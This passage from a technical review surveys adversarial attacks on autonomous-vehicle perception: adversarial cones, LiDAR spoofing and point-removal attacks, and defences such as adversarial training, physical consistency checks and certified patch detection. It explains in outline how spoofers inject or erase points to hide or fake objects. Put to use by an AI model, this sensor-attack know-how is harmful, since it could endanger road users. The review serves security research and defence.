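| BEVFormer | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.103 (85.5%) | not tested |

Random colours that changed the image by about as much did not lower the confidence, so the optimised pattern caused the drop, rather than the cone's unusual appearance. This is a better control than the ordinary car in *Adv3D* because the object stays in the same place and covers the same background.

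Cui and colleagues then gave the fusion detectors the adversarial cone in one sensor and the ordinary cone in the other. For DeepInteraction, the altered images alone reduced the confidence to 0.049, while the altered LiDAR data alone reduced it only to 0.366. For BEVFusion, the LiDAR data had the larger effect, reducing the confidence to 0.241, compared with 0.372 for the images. The 2021 finding by Tu and colleagues that the camera is the weak point therefore does not hold for every fusion detector or every object.

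When the team inserted the cone only into BEVFusion's newest LiDAR sweep, and not the earlier ones, the confidence in the ordinary cone was 0.327 instead of 0.443. The confidence in the adversarial cone hardly changed, at 0.191 and 0.180. A study that ignored the earlier sweeps would therefore underestimate both how well the detector normally finds the cone and how much the attack reduces detection.

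An ordinary cone in the earlier frames raised BEVFormer's final confidence from 0.103 to 0.239, even though the current image was the same. Xie and colleagues had also found that clean earlier frames help a detector withstand an attack on the current one. With a real adversarial cone, the only clean frames would be those recorded before it came into view.

The attack on BEVFormer weakens at longer distances. For a cone optimised for several angles at 6.5 m, BEVFormer's average confidence was 0.068 at that distance, 0.279 at 8 m and 0.596 at 10 m. An approaching car would probably detect the cone before it came close enough for the pattern to work. The attack on DeepInteraction worked at every distance tested, from 5 to 10 m. At 50 km/h a car covers 10 m in about 0.7 seconds, so whether the cone stays hidden in traffic depends mostly on longer distances, which the team did not test.

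## Spoofed LiDAR returns

An attacker can also alter a LiDAR scan without placing any object in the scene, by firing a laser at the sensor. A LiDAR calculates the distance to a point as:

r = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and reflection. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real reflection therefore produces a point 15 m too far away. Researchers call this spoofing.

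In most spoofing studies, researchers first use a laser experiment to measure how many points an attacker can add or remove, and how accurately. They then make similar changes, within those limits, to recorded frames, usually from KITTI, and run detectors on them. Most of these experiments used the Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-beam sensor. According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), the number of points an attacker could control on this sensor rose from 60 in 2019 to more than 6,000 in 2023. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes another attack from 2023, PLA-LiDAR, that also injected thousands of points.

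### Why sparse points pass for a car

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) used only 60 spoofed points to make a detector from Baidu's Apollo driving software report a car 5 to 8 m ahead. A real car at that distance normally has about 2,000 points in a KITTI scan. The attack optimised the points against Apollo's own network. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) made 20 such patterns that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN.

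Sun and colleagues attribute a weakness shared by all three detectors to the way they handle occlusion. Real scans contain many cars with few points because the cars are far away or partly hidden by another object, and detectors have to learn to recognise them from the visible points alone. A nearby, unobstructed car cannot look like this, because its surface would return many more points and block the beams behind it. However, the detectors do not check whether anything in the scene explains the missing points.

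To test this, the team took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI's validation scans and moved their points to 5 to 8 m ahead, with nothing in between. All three detectors still found every car, and in 99.5% of cases their confidence changed by less than 10%. The results were similar for 100 cars from more than 30 m away. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the points' position and surroundings changed.

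One spoofing attack inserts sparse point patterns into KITTI scans, copying them either from hidden cars in KITTI or from a 3D car model. It needs no access to the detector. The attack counted as successful if the detector reported a car at the target location with confidence above its default threshold. With more than 60 points, it succeeded over 80% of the time on PointPillars, PointRCNN and Apollo 5.0, and the rate levelled off at about 85% above 80 points. PointPillars and PointRCNN were trained on KITTI, and Apollo 5.0 on its own data. Success rates also rose as PointPillars and PointRCNN became more accurate during training, as expected if learning to find hidden cars creates the weakness.

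In the laser experiment, the team could inject up to 200 points within a 10° angle. They made only preliminary attempts to reproduce the car patterns with the laser, so the success rates come from digitally altered point clouds. Real laser returns not arranged into a pattern rarely fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN, so the shape the points form matters.

### False points and a camera

A fusion detector can compare false LiDAR points with the camera image. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues tested this on KITTI's validation set in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Attacks that inserted a false car without regard to the image generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three fusion detectors: AVOD, Frustum PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet. A fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false positives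 even on unaltered data.

The image had more influence on AVOD here than in Park and colleagues' experiments, where AVOD mostly followed the LiDAR when the two sensors recorded different scenes. This may be because Park's team used complete scans of real cars, which are stronger evidence of a car than a cluster of at most 200 points.

Hallyburton and colleagues then developed an attack whose false LiDAR points are consistent with the camera image. A single image shows an object's direction but not its distance. Extending the object's image box into the scene forms a widening pyramid called a frustum, and LiDAR points anywhere inside it match the object in the image. The attacker therefore places false points within a real car's frustum, in front of or behind the car. In one example, 20 false points placed 7 m behind a car made Frustum PointNet draw its box around them and miss the real car,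 which had 238 points.

The team tested spoofed points on the cars that each of seven detectors had found in the validation frames, using 2 to 200 points placed from 10 m nearer than the car to 30 m beyond it. For nearly all cars 15 to 40 m away, some combination of number and distance created a false detection. At 35 m, some combination hid about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet. These figures count a car as vulnerable if any combination worked. An attacker on the road would have to choose one without seeing the detector's output, so would succeed less often.

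Randomly positioned points worked about as well as points that followed a car's outline. Hallyburton's random clusters had a standard deviation of 0.5 m across, 0.2 m in height and only 0.1 m in depth, so they still roughly resembled the back of a car. This may explain why they worked when Sun and colleagues' unarranged laser returns failed.

### Removing real returns

By default, most LiDARs record only the strongest return in each direction, so a strong false pulse replaces the real point. Hau, Co and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, used this to hide objects. They picked an object's points at random and moved them a random distance farther out along their beams. They tested the attack only digitally, on KITTI's validation set. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty, in per cent. Point-GNN is a detector that links nearby points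 into a graph.

| Maximum points moved | PointRCNN | Point-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.61 | 88.82 |
| 10 | 65.09 | 78.33 |
| 40 | 54.36 | 62.50 |
| 100 | 40.97 | 43.89 |
| 200 | 31.05 | 28.01 |

The attack had much less effect on objects close to the sensor, where 200 points are a small share of the points on a car. It also seems to allow up to 200 spoofed points for each car in the frame, although that limit came from one spoofer aimed at one narrow part of the scan. The drop in AP therefore overstates what a single spoofer could do to a whole scene.

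*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that removes real points from a LiDAR scan. LiDARs and driving software discard returns from very close to the sensor, for example within 40 cm, because these are often unreliable. The attacker fires strong pulses timed to appear inside this zone. The sensor records these pulses instead of the real reflections, and the sensor or driving software then discards them. In a laboratory, the team could reliably clear a 45° wedge of a VLP-16 scan.

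The detector tests used 100 vehicles and 100 pedestrians from KITTI, 6 to 28 m away, and removed the LiDAR points in a gradually wider wedge. To make the attack harder, the tests favoured objects that Apollo detected with high confidence. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that three fusion systems still detected, each at its default overlap threshold.

| Width of wedge | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
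|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 72 | 82 | 44 |
| 3° | 56 | 72 | 23 |
| 6° | 37 | 43 | 15 |
| 9° | 28 | 21 | 6 |
| 15° | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 24° | 6 | 8 | 0 |

A 24° wedge removed every LiDAR point from the vehicles, so failures were expected. With narrower wedges, detection often failed even though some points remained. The images were intact throughout, but a camera cannot make up for missing LiDAR data in Autoware, an open-source driving system that confirms an object only if its camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half.

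PointPillars stopped detecting the vehicles at 6°, and Apollo's LiDAR detector stopped at 15°. Apollo's default confidence threshold was 0.1, compared with 0.5 for PointPillars, so this difference does not show that Apollo's detector is more robust.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* describes removing whole wedges of points as more powerful than shifting or adding a few, and attributes this to better spoofing hardware.

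### What changes with newer LiDARs

The attacks by Sun, Hallyburton and Cao's teams depend on predicting when the LiDAR will fire. Sato and colleagues tested whether this works on other sensors, using nine LiDARs in all. They measured injection on seven and could place a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c, another older model, fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Most newer models randomly vary the time between pulses, and the Hesai XT32 appears to code its pulses and reject those that do not match.

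The team then simulated the effect on detectors. They moved each point x of a false car along its beam:

x′ = x + (δ_timing + δ_point + δ_frame) · x / ‖x‖

Here δ_timing is the error from the LiDAR's random timing. The other two errors come from the spoofer. δ_point differs for each point and has a standard deviation of 10 cm, while δ_frame shifts the whole pattern and has a standard deviation of 35 cm. The team placed the false car at 15 distances, from 0 to 14 m, in one scene based on KITTI. They counted any detection that overlapped the car's intended area as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent for KITTI-trained detectors.

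| LiDAR simulated | Timing error | PointPillars | SECOND | Part-A² | 3DSSD | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 100 | 100 | 80 | 93 | 97 |
| Helios | 1.5 m (std. dev.) | 2 | 54 | 41 | 7 | 24 |
| L515 | 7.5 m (std. dev.) | 0 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Horizon | up to 45 m | 39 | 35 | 21 | 30 | 17 |
| OS1-32 | up to 58 m | 47 | 38 | 21 | 28 | 23 |
| Pixell | up to 191 m | 60 | 21 | 20 | 8 | 43 |

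Random timing clearly reduces the success rate, but the attack on PointPillars succeeded far more often with an error of up to 191 m than with one of 7.5 m, even though the larger error should destroy the shape of a car more thoroughly. Some of these successes may be detections of scattered points that happened to overlap the target area, which the loose success rule would count.

Coded pulses gave less protection against false cars. The XT32 still let through about 100 false points, and when Sato and colleagues reduced the pattern to 100 random points, the success rate fell by only 3% on average. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that 60 to 80 points are enough to create a false car. On the VLP-16, an attacker no longer needs to exploit the occlusion weakness, because 6,000 points are more than enough to imitate a complete nearby car.

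Cao and colleagues' removal attack also fails on the newer sensors because it requires precise timing. Sato and colleagues developed high-frequency removal, which fires pulses faster than the LiDAR does, so that one reaches the sensor during every measurement. At a frequency f, it scatters the real points at random distances of up to c/(2f), or 150 m at the 1 MHz they used. It worked about as well as the earlier attack in most of the simulated tests. Its success rate was 35% lower on average with the Helios than with the VLP-16, and 63% lower with the XT32, so coded pulses protect better against removal than against false cars. Apollo failed to detect five real vehicles for more than ten seconds in a physical test.

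*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still lists high-frequency removal among the most effective spoofing attacks and describes existing countermeasures as insufficient.

There is little evidence on spoofing for nuScenes. Sato and colleagues ran a nuScenes-trained PointPillars in the same KITTI-based scene, and the false-car attack succeeded every time at every level of timing error, compared with an average of 30% for the KITTI-trained version. They attribute the gap to the training data. But the attack succeeded even with errors of up to 191 m, so the detector might report a car there without any spoofing. Only a run without false points could rule this out. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested laser spoofing on nuScenes frames.

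### From KITTI frames to moving vehicles

Sato and colleagues did not include KITTI's 64-beam LiDAR among the nine models they tested, and the experiments behind the KITTI attacks used the 16-beam VLP-16. A KITTI result therefore shows how a detector responds if a certain pattern of points reaches it. Most newer LiDARs make it hard to produce the pattern for a false car. Removal attacks carry over better to these sensors, because the high-frequency attack does not depend on the firing schedule. Detectors trained on newer sensors' point clouds, which differ in density, may also respond differently to the same attack.

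The attacker must also keep the laser on a small sensor as the vehicle moves. In Hallyburton and colleagues' physical demonstration, the spoofer and the victim's LiDAR were stationary. Cao and colleagues drove a car towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h and removed at least 90% of the cone's points with a success rate of 92.7%, but that rate measures lost points rather than missed detections. *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper on attacks at cruising speed, described aiming from the roadside as a major difficulty. Later work includes a 2025 paper on laser attacks at high speed and long distance, cited in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which uses mirrors to spoof LiDAR.

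A false detection must also last long enough to affect driving. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated ten injections over two seconds at an intersection, and their tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision about a second later. The tracker used only the output of a camera-LiDAR detector, while a fully equipped vehicle may also have radar or a second LiDAR at a different angle. Testing the whole system would also require keeping the laser on target while the vehicle brakes or steers in response.

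## Defences tested on the two datasets

Most defences tested on KITTI and nuScenes either alter the input before detection or retrain the detector on attacked data. A few check the detector's output for signs of an attack. How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on whether the attacker knew about it when preparing the attack.

### Transforming the point cloud

An attacker fits an adversarial perturbation to exact coordinates, so a small change to the whole scan may disrupt the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested seven such changes separately on their eight KITTI detectors. The changes were flipping the scan, enlarging it by 2.5%, rotating it by 22.5° around the vertical axis, rounding the coordinates to the nearest centimetre, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, keeping a random 95% of the points, and removing outliers. After a flip, enlargement or rotation, they reversed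 the change on the predicted boxes.

The first test used adversarial examples made with PGD and a 10 cm budget against the undefended detectors, and transformed them afterwards. The second test was an adaptive attack, which applied PGD to the transformed scan. The table gives mAP ratios in per cent. The averages cover all eight detectors, and those for the adaptive attack are calculated from the paper's separate figures.

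| Transformation | PointPillars, fixed attack | PointPillars, adaptive attack | Average, fixed attack | Average, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.28 | 7.28 | 47.29 | 47.29 |
| Flip | 41.73 | 8.62 | 57.38 | 47.13 |
| Enlarge | 52.13 | 7.71 | 54.14 | 47.51 |
| Rotate | 59.52 | 7.66 | 59.88 | 47.80 |
| Round | 11.53 | 7.75 | 48.03 | 47.59 |
| Add noise | 14.08 | 6.83 | 48.49 | 45.87 |
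| Sample | 9.46 | 7.51 | 51.69 | 47.48 |
| Remove outliers | 9.38 | 7.08 | 47.75 | 44.21 |

Rotation raised PointPillars' ratio from 7.28% to 59.52% against the fixed attack, but the ratio was only 7.66% against the adaptive attack.

Simple geometry explains why. If f is the detector and R the rotation, the defended system computes R⁻¹f(RX). The attacker runs PGD on the rotated scan RX, finds a harmful change δ′, and adds R⁻¹δ′ to the original scan:

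R(X + R⁻¹δ′) = RX + δ′

The detector then receives exactly the input the attacker intended. Rotation preserves distances, so no point has to move farther than it would without the defence. Rotating the scan invalidates old adversarial examples without making new ones harder to find.

The fixed attack was therefore a transfer test, and PointPillars had already withstood perturbations made on other detectors, although its performance collapsed under those made on PointPillars itself. A fixed attack can prove that a defence fails, but a good score against one is no evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

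Zhang and colleagues justify the adaptive test with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. They did not test a secret, random rotation angle, which a defender could argue would serve as a key. However, their noise defence is also random, and the attacker got around it by averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the scan. The adaptive result for random sampling is less conclusive, because the paper describes the attacker as starting from the transformed scan, which would reveal something a real attacker wouldn't know, namely which points had survived.

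The comparisons cover only attacked scans, so they don't measure how much the transformations reduce accuracy on clean scans. Under the adaptive attack, the detectors performed worse with outlier removal than with no defence, perhaps because it also removes useful points. Zhang and colleagues ran the adaptive test only for attacks that move points. Against attacks that add points, enlarging the scan raised the average ratio from 81.89% to 87.58%, but that test used only a fixed attack. No transformation helped much against attacks that remove points.

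### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights θ instead of its input. In its standard form, it solves two nested problems:

minimise, over θ, the average of max L(X + δ, G; θ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In adversarial training, the inner problem is to find the attack, and the outer problem is to train the detector on the attacked scans. Running 40 steps of PGD for every training scan would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues used a single gradient step with a 5 cm limit. They then tested the detectors against 40-step PGD with a 10 cm limit.

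Their own variant, balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), computes one loss on the clean scan and another on the attacked scan, then gives more weight to the larger. It first converts the losses into two numbers that add up to one:

p_clean = e^(−L_clean) / (e^(−L_clean) + e^(−L_adv)), and p_adv = 1 − p_clean

It then calculates a weight v for each loss and combines them:

v = −(1 − p)² · log p + 0.5

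L_total = (v_clean · L_clean + v_adv · L_adv) / (v_clean + v_adv)

If the clean loss is 0.5 and the adversarial loss is 1.5, the clean scan gets 30% of the weight and the attacked scan gets 70%. If the losses are equal, each scan gets half. The constant 0.5 keeps the easier scan from losing nearly all its weight.

The table gives mAP in per cent on clean scans and on scans with moved points.

| Detector | Ordinary training, clean / attacked | Adversarial training, clean / attacked | BAFT, clean / attacked |
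|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 / 49.30 | 65.62 / 84.99 | 70.35 / 77.27 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 74.36 / 59.67 | 73.19 / 69.71 | 76.61 / 78.42 |
| PDV | 75.91 / 46.77 | 71.65 / 87.61 | 74.34 / 76.61 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 / 56.22 | 72.68 / 83.29 | 74.12 / 82.11 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 / 4.90 | 64.69 / 47.16 | 65.16 / 44.94 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 / 35.37 | 73.31 / 60.53 | 75.23 / 67.48 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 / 13.63 | 69.90 / 34.67 | 71.33 / 31.81 |
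| PointRCNN | 72.62 / 10.49 | 70.94 / 38.36 | 72.27 / 35.24 |

Adversarial training lowered clean mAP by about four points for both SECOND and PDV. With BAFT, SECOND gained 0.7 points and PDV lost 1.6. When the two losses were added without weights, PDV scored 73.59% on clean scans and 72.48% on attacked ones, both lower than with weighting.

Neither adversarial training nor BAFT worked for every attack. When Zhang and colleagues trained PointRCNN on scans with added points, its mAP fell from 72.62% to 36.93% on clean scans and from 56.80% to 30.35% under that attack. BAFT reduced these losses, scoring 63.14% and 54.54%, but ordinary training still did better in both cases.

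BAFT also raised mAP under natural corruptions. A SECOND model trained on scans with removed points gained 3.12 mAP points when laser beams were missing and 0.88 in simulated snow.

### Why do some detectors score higher under attack?

When the attack moved points, seven of the sixteen retrained detectors scored higher on attacked scans than on clean ones. After adversarial training, SECOND had an mAP of 84.99% under attack and 65.62% on clean data, and PDV had 87.61% and 71.65%. These scores under attack cannot measure worst-case robustness. An attacker can always leave a scan unchanged, so SECOND's mAP under the strongest attack is at most 65.62%.

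One possible explanation is label leakage, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described for image classifiers in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2017). A single-step attack that uses the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the label. A network trained on such images can learn to work out the label from the change, so it becomes more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

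Something similar could happen in a point cloud. The attack computes its gradient from the true boxes, so how it moves points depends on where the labelled objects are. A detector trained on the attacked scans might learn to use these shifts to find cars that it misses in clean scans. Zhang and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. One reason to doubt it is that the final test used 40-step PGD, which may leave a less regular pattern than the single step used in training.

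The attack itself may also be the cause. All seven cases involve voxel-based detectors, for which Zhang and colleagues reversed the direction of the gradient steps because the ordinary direction worked poorly. Even without retraining, SECOND scored above its clean mAP in some tests with ordinary steps. Retraining may have changed how the detectors respond, so that the reversed steps help them. No retrained detector beat its clean score when the attacker removed points, which involves no step direction. That fits this explanation slightly better, although removing points may simply give the network less information about the labels.

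Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they made new adversarial examples for the retrained detectors or reused those made for the originals. If they reused them, the attack was not adaptive, and even the plausible gains of PointPillars and the point-based detectors would be gains against transferred examples only.

One experiment could separate the explanations. It would keep the retrained weights fixed and make new attacks with 40-step PGD, once using the true boxes and once using the boxes the detector predicts on the clean scan. Predicted boxes cannot reveal an object that the detector missed. Both versions would be run with ordinary and with reversed steps. If the detectors beat their clean scores only when the attack used true boxes, the labels leaked. If they did so only with reversed steps, whichever boxes the attack used, the attack was badly aimed. No later study seems to have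 run this check.

### Training on deformed or repainted cars

Other teams trained detectors on more realistic changes than freely moved points. *3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021) deformed cars in KITTI scans, mainly to help detectors recognise damaged and unusual vehicles. The team filled a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, 20 cm apart, and optimised the arrows to lower a detector's confidence. Nearby arrows determined how each LiDAR point moved along its own laser beam, with a 30 cm limit on the arrows. The team used one set of arrows for many cars instead of optimising a new set for each.

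Lehner and colleagues trained PointPillars on scenes in which one random car was deformed. Its AP for moderate cars barely changed, from 77.11% to 77.13%. Deformations hid 63.4% of the cars that the ordinary PointPillars had detected, but only 21.8% after the training. Training with deformations that had not been adversarially optimised gave almost no protection, with attacks still succeeding 60.0% of the time, so the benefit came from the optimisation. Deforming every car in every training scene reduced clean AP to 59.30%, because the training data then contained no normal cars.

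The attack on the retrained PointPillars appears to have been adaptive, since the paper says the arrows were learned on the defended model. Lehner and colleagues also used the same arrows on SECOND and Part-A², where the attack's success rate fell from 54.9% to 18.3% and from 50.5% to 18.7%, respectively. But all these tests used the same kind of smooth deformation as the training. A method that optimised each point of each car separately, also with a 30 cm limit, hid 95.9% of cars from the ordinary PointPillars, and the paper does not report results for this method against the retrained detector.

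On nuScenes, Li and colleagues tried to protect a detector from *Adv3D*'s textured car. Making a new texture at every training step would have taken too long, so they stored many images of one finished car and pasted them into 30% of the training images. Retraining raised mAP against that texture from 13.2% to 18.1%, but the retrained detector scored only 13.0% against a new texture made in the same way. An attacker who knew that the defender had trained on an older texture could therefore defeat the defence by making a new one.

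Clean mAP also rose slightly, from 24.8% to 25.5%, but the baseline is questionable. The attacked score of 13.2% matches BEVDet's in the main results, but BEVDet's clean mAP there was 30.7%. The defence may have improved a poorly trained model, so the result doesn't establish that it would preserve the clean mAP of a well-trained one.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on road posters in 2025, but this defence had a similar limit. It protected the detectors much better against a single fixed poster than against a generator that could produce many. Training on examples of an attack works best when the attacker has few other designs to use.

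### Physical checks on LiDAR points

Spoofed points can break physical rules that real objects obey. For example, a real car stops beams from reaching the space behind it. In the 2020 study that presented their attack, Sun and colleagues used this rule in a check called CARLO, which examines the space inside and behind each predicted box and rejects the car if too many beams have passed through. CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. They also proposed a detector design, sequential view fusion, which adds a view of the scan from the sensor's position and reduced the rate to about 2.3%.

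A check of this kind can only remove boxes, so it lowers clean accuracy when it rejects real objects. Car windows also let some beams through, so a strict threshold would reject some real cars.

Stronger attacks weaken the check for returns behind a detected car. Hallyburton and colleagues reported in 2021 that their frustum attack, which places false points in line with a real car, could evade existing spoofing defences. Later spoofers could inject thousands of points into a VLP-16 scan. If false points replace the real return on every beam that a nearby car would block, the check finds nothing behind the false car. Removal attacks leave no box to check, so a defence against them would have to look for missing returns.

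### Certified detection under patch attacks

Testing a defence against one attack does not show whether it would stop a better one. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) instead proved that certain objects in KITTI's camera images are safe from any attack confined to one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The test images measured 224 by 740 pixels, so the patch covered about 0.6% of the area.

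An ordinary 2D detector, such as YOLOv4, supplies the boxes. A second network estimates how likely it is that each part of the image contains an object. Each of its features depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a patch can affect only a limited number of them. With patch width p, region width r and spacing s between regions, the limit in each direction is:

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

The feature map's size implies a spacing of 8 pixels, which gives (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the map's 2,136. The system raises an alert if the second network finds strong evidence of an object where the ordinary detector predicts no box.

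To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal assume the worst case for every possible patch position by setting to zero all the evidence the patch could affect. They then check whether enough evidence remains inside the object's box. If enough remains for every position, no patch can make the system miss the object without an alert.

The table gives the percentage of labelled objects certified, with each detector set to find 80% of objects on clean images. The last two columns give AP without and with the defence. Xiang and Mittal certified objects in 500 validation images.

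| Detector | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it | Clean AP, undefended | Clean AP, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 30.6 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 93.1 | 92.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 31.6 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 89.9 | 89.1 |

The defence lowers AP on clean images by less than one point, and it raised false alerts on 1.7% of them with YOLOv4 and 1.4% with Faster R-CNN. It protects least against patches on the object itself, where an attacker would most naturally put one. An object fails certification if even one patch position is vulnerable, so an uncertified object may still be hard to hide. The guarantee doesn't cover larger patches or several patches at once.

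The guarantee also counts an alert as a success. An alert indicates that something may be hidden, but not necessarily what or where, and an attacker might trigger alerts to make the vehicle stop. The certificate also does not cover attacks that create false detections or change an object's predicted class.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes a later certified defence that returns boxes instead of an alert. It draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image and covers one side of one line at a time, which produces 4k partly covered images. If one of them hides the whole patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can still find the object there. The method then merges duplicate boxes in a way that the attacker cannot exploit to remove a sufficiently good one. It needs 4k + 1 runs of the detector for each image, which is a heavy load for a real-time system.

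## Pedestrians and cyclists compared with cars

Many attack studies average their results over several classes or test only cars. The few that report classes separately show that LiDAR attacks usually reduce AP by a larger proportion for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars. There is much less evidence for cameras, because most research on hiding people from camera detectors uses photographs from outside the driving datasets.

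### Recent LiDAR detectors on nuScenes

In their 2026 benchmark, Chandorkar and colleagues give separate results for cars and for a "safety-critical" group of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The table shows the relative drop in AP, in per cent, first for cars and then for the safety-critical group.

| Detector | Points moved | Points added | Points removed | Features altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
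| PointPillars | 10.0 / 23.9 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 8.6 / 26.1 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 / 38.9 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 |
| CenterPoint | 65.5 / 85.8 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 16.6 / 41.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 / 81.5 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 |

The combined group lost more AP than cars in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions involve PointPillars, which lost far more AP on cars than on the combined group when the attacker added points, and somewhat more when the attacker removed them.

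Testing only cars can also change how detectors compare. When the attacker moved points, FocalFormer3D looked much more robust than CenterPoint on cars, but the two were almost equally vulnerable on the combined group.

Under the same attack, CenterPoint's average confidence fell by 41.8% for cars but only 15.5% for the combined group, even though the group lost more AP. A safety monitor that looks for falling confidence could therefore miss the larger AP loss.

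The paper's main results do not include a separate figure for pedestrians. The group may also include parked bicycles and motorcycles, because nuScenes has classes for these vehicles rather than their riders.

### Object size and vulnerability

In *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025) report results for each class separately. They trained a small network to raise a detector's detection loss by altering its voxel features, and used it to attack SECOND on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes. The KITTI rows in the table are for objects of moderate difficulty.

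| Dataset | Class | Clean AP (%) | AP under attack (%) | Points lost | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Car | 77.4 | 77.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| KITTI | Pedestrian | 53.0 | 45.8 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| KITTI | Cyclist | 66.4 | 55.7 | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| nuScenes | Barrier | 65.4 | 20.7 | 44.7 | 68.3 |
| nuScenes | Pedestrian | 83.0 | 56.7 | 26.3 | 31.7 |
| nuScenes | Traffic cone | 63.7 | 44.7 | 19.0 | 29.8 |
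| nuScenes | Bicycle | 33.7 | 23.9 | 9.8 | 29.1 |
| nuScenes | Motorcycle | 55.1 | 43.9 | 11.2 | 20.3 |
| nuScenes | Construction vehicle | 16.4 | 14.5 | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| nuScenes | Truck | 51.5 | 45.7 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| nuScenes | Trailer | 33.2 | 30.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| nuScenes | Car | 84.5 | 77.0 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| nuScenes | Bus | 67.5 | 63.9 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

Abraha and colleagues conclude that smaller objects are more vulnerable. The nuScenes results support this for small objects compared with vehicles, but vulnerability did not rise steadily as size decreased. Detection performance fell by a larger share for trucks than for cars, and it fell by far the most for barriers, which are medium-sized. The paper attributes the drop for barriers to their thin, elongated shape.

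KITTI's three classes are too few to establish a relationship between object size and vulnerability. The paper variously describes small objects as three times, 10 to 15 times and nearly a hundred times as vulnerable as cars. These ratios mean little because the attack hardly affected cars, and AP for hard cars rose slightly. The tables also lack results for random changes of the same size, so they do not show whether small objects are especially sensitive to adversarial changes or to any change.

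The clean scores in the table give a rough range for the pedestrian losses within Chandorkar and colleagues' combined figures. Suppose their CenterPoint had the clean AP shown in the table for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, the combined AP is the mean of the three, and no class improved under attack. Pedestrians could then have lost anywhere from none to 66% of their AP in the 31.7% drop after point removal. The 85.8% drop after points were moved is more informative, because pedestrians would have lost at least 70%.

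### Removed points on KITTI

In 2021, Hau and colleagues tested a removal attack on cars, pedestrians and cyclists separately. The attack moves an object's points farther out along the laser beams. The table shows the relative drops in AP, in per cent, calculated from their results for objects of moderate difficulty.

| Detector | Maximum points moved | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
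| PointRCNN | 10 | 17.2 | 21.7 | 30.7 |
| PointRCNN | 40 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 56.8 |
| PointRCNN | 200 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Point-GNN | 10 | 11.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Point-GNN | 40 | 29.6 | 21.0 | 43.0 |
| Point-GNN | 200 | 68.5 | 62.1 | 94.3 |

Hau and colleagues say that the attack affected cyclists most, then pedestrians, then cars. That order holds for PointRCNN, but Point-GNN lost a smaller share of its AP for pedestrians than for cars at every budget.

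KITTI's difficulty levels may explain why the order changes. With 200 points, both detectors lost a larger share for pedestrians than for cars on easy objects, but a smaller share on hard ones. Easy cars tend to be close and fully visible, so they have more LiDAR points than detection requires. Hard cars are often distant or partly hidden, so they lose most of this advantage.

No later study seems to have repeated this comparison on KITTI. The closest comparison is Chandorkar and colleagues' removal attack on nuScenes, in which the combined group lost more than cars on three of the four detectors.

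### Possible causes

A person returns fewer LiDAR points than a nearby car, so a fixed number of spoofed points changes a larger share of them. Hau and colleagues found their attack highly effective against smaller objects beyond 11 m, where they have few points. But point count cannot fully explain this vulnerability. In Chandorkar and colleagues' tests, attacks that moved points succeeded about equally often on sparse and dense objects with CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, yet these attacks caused the combined group's largest losses.

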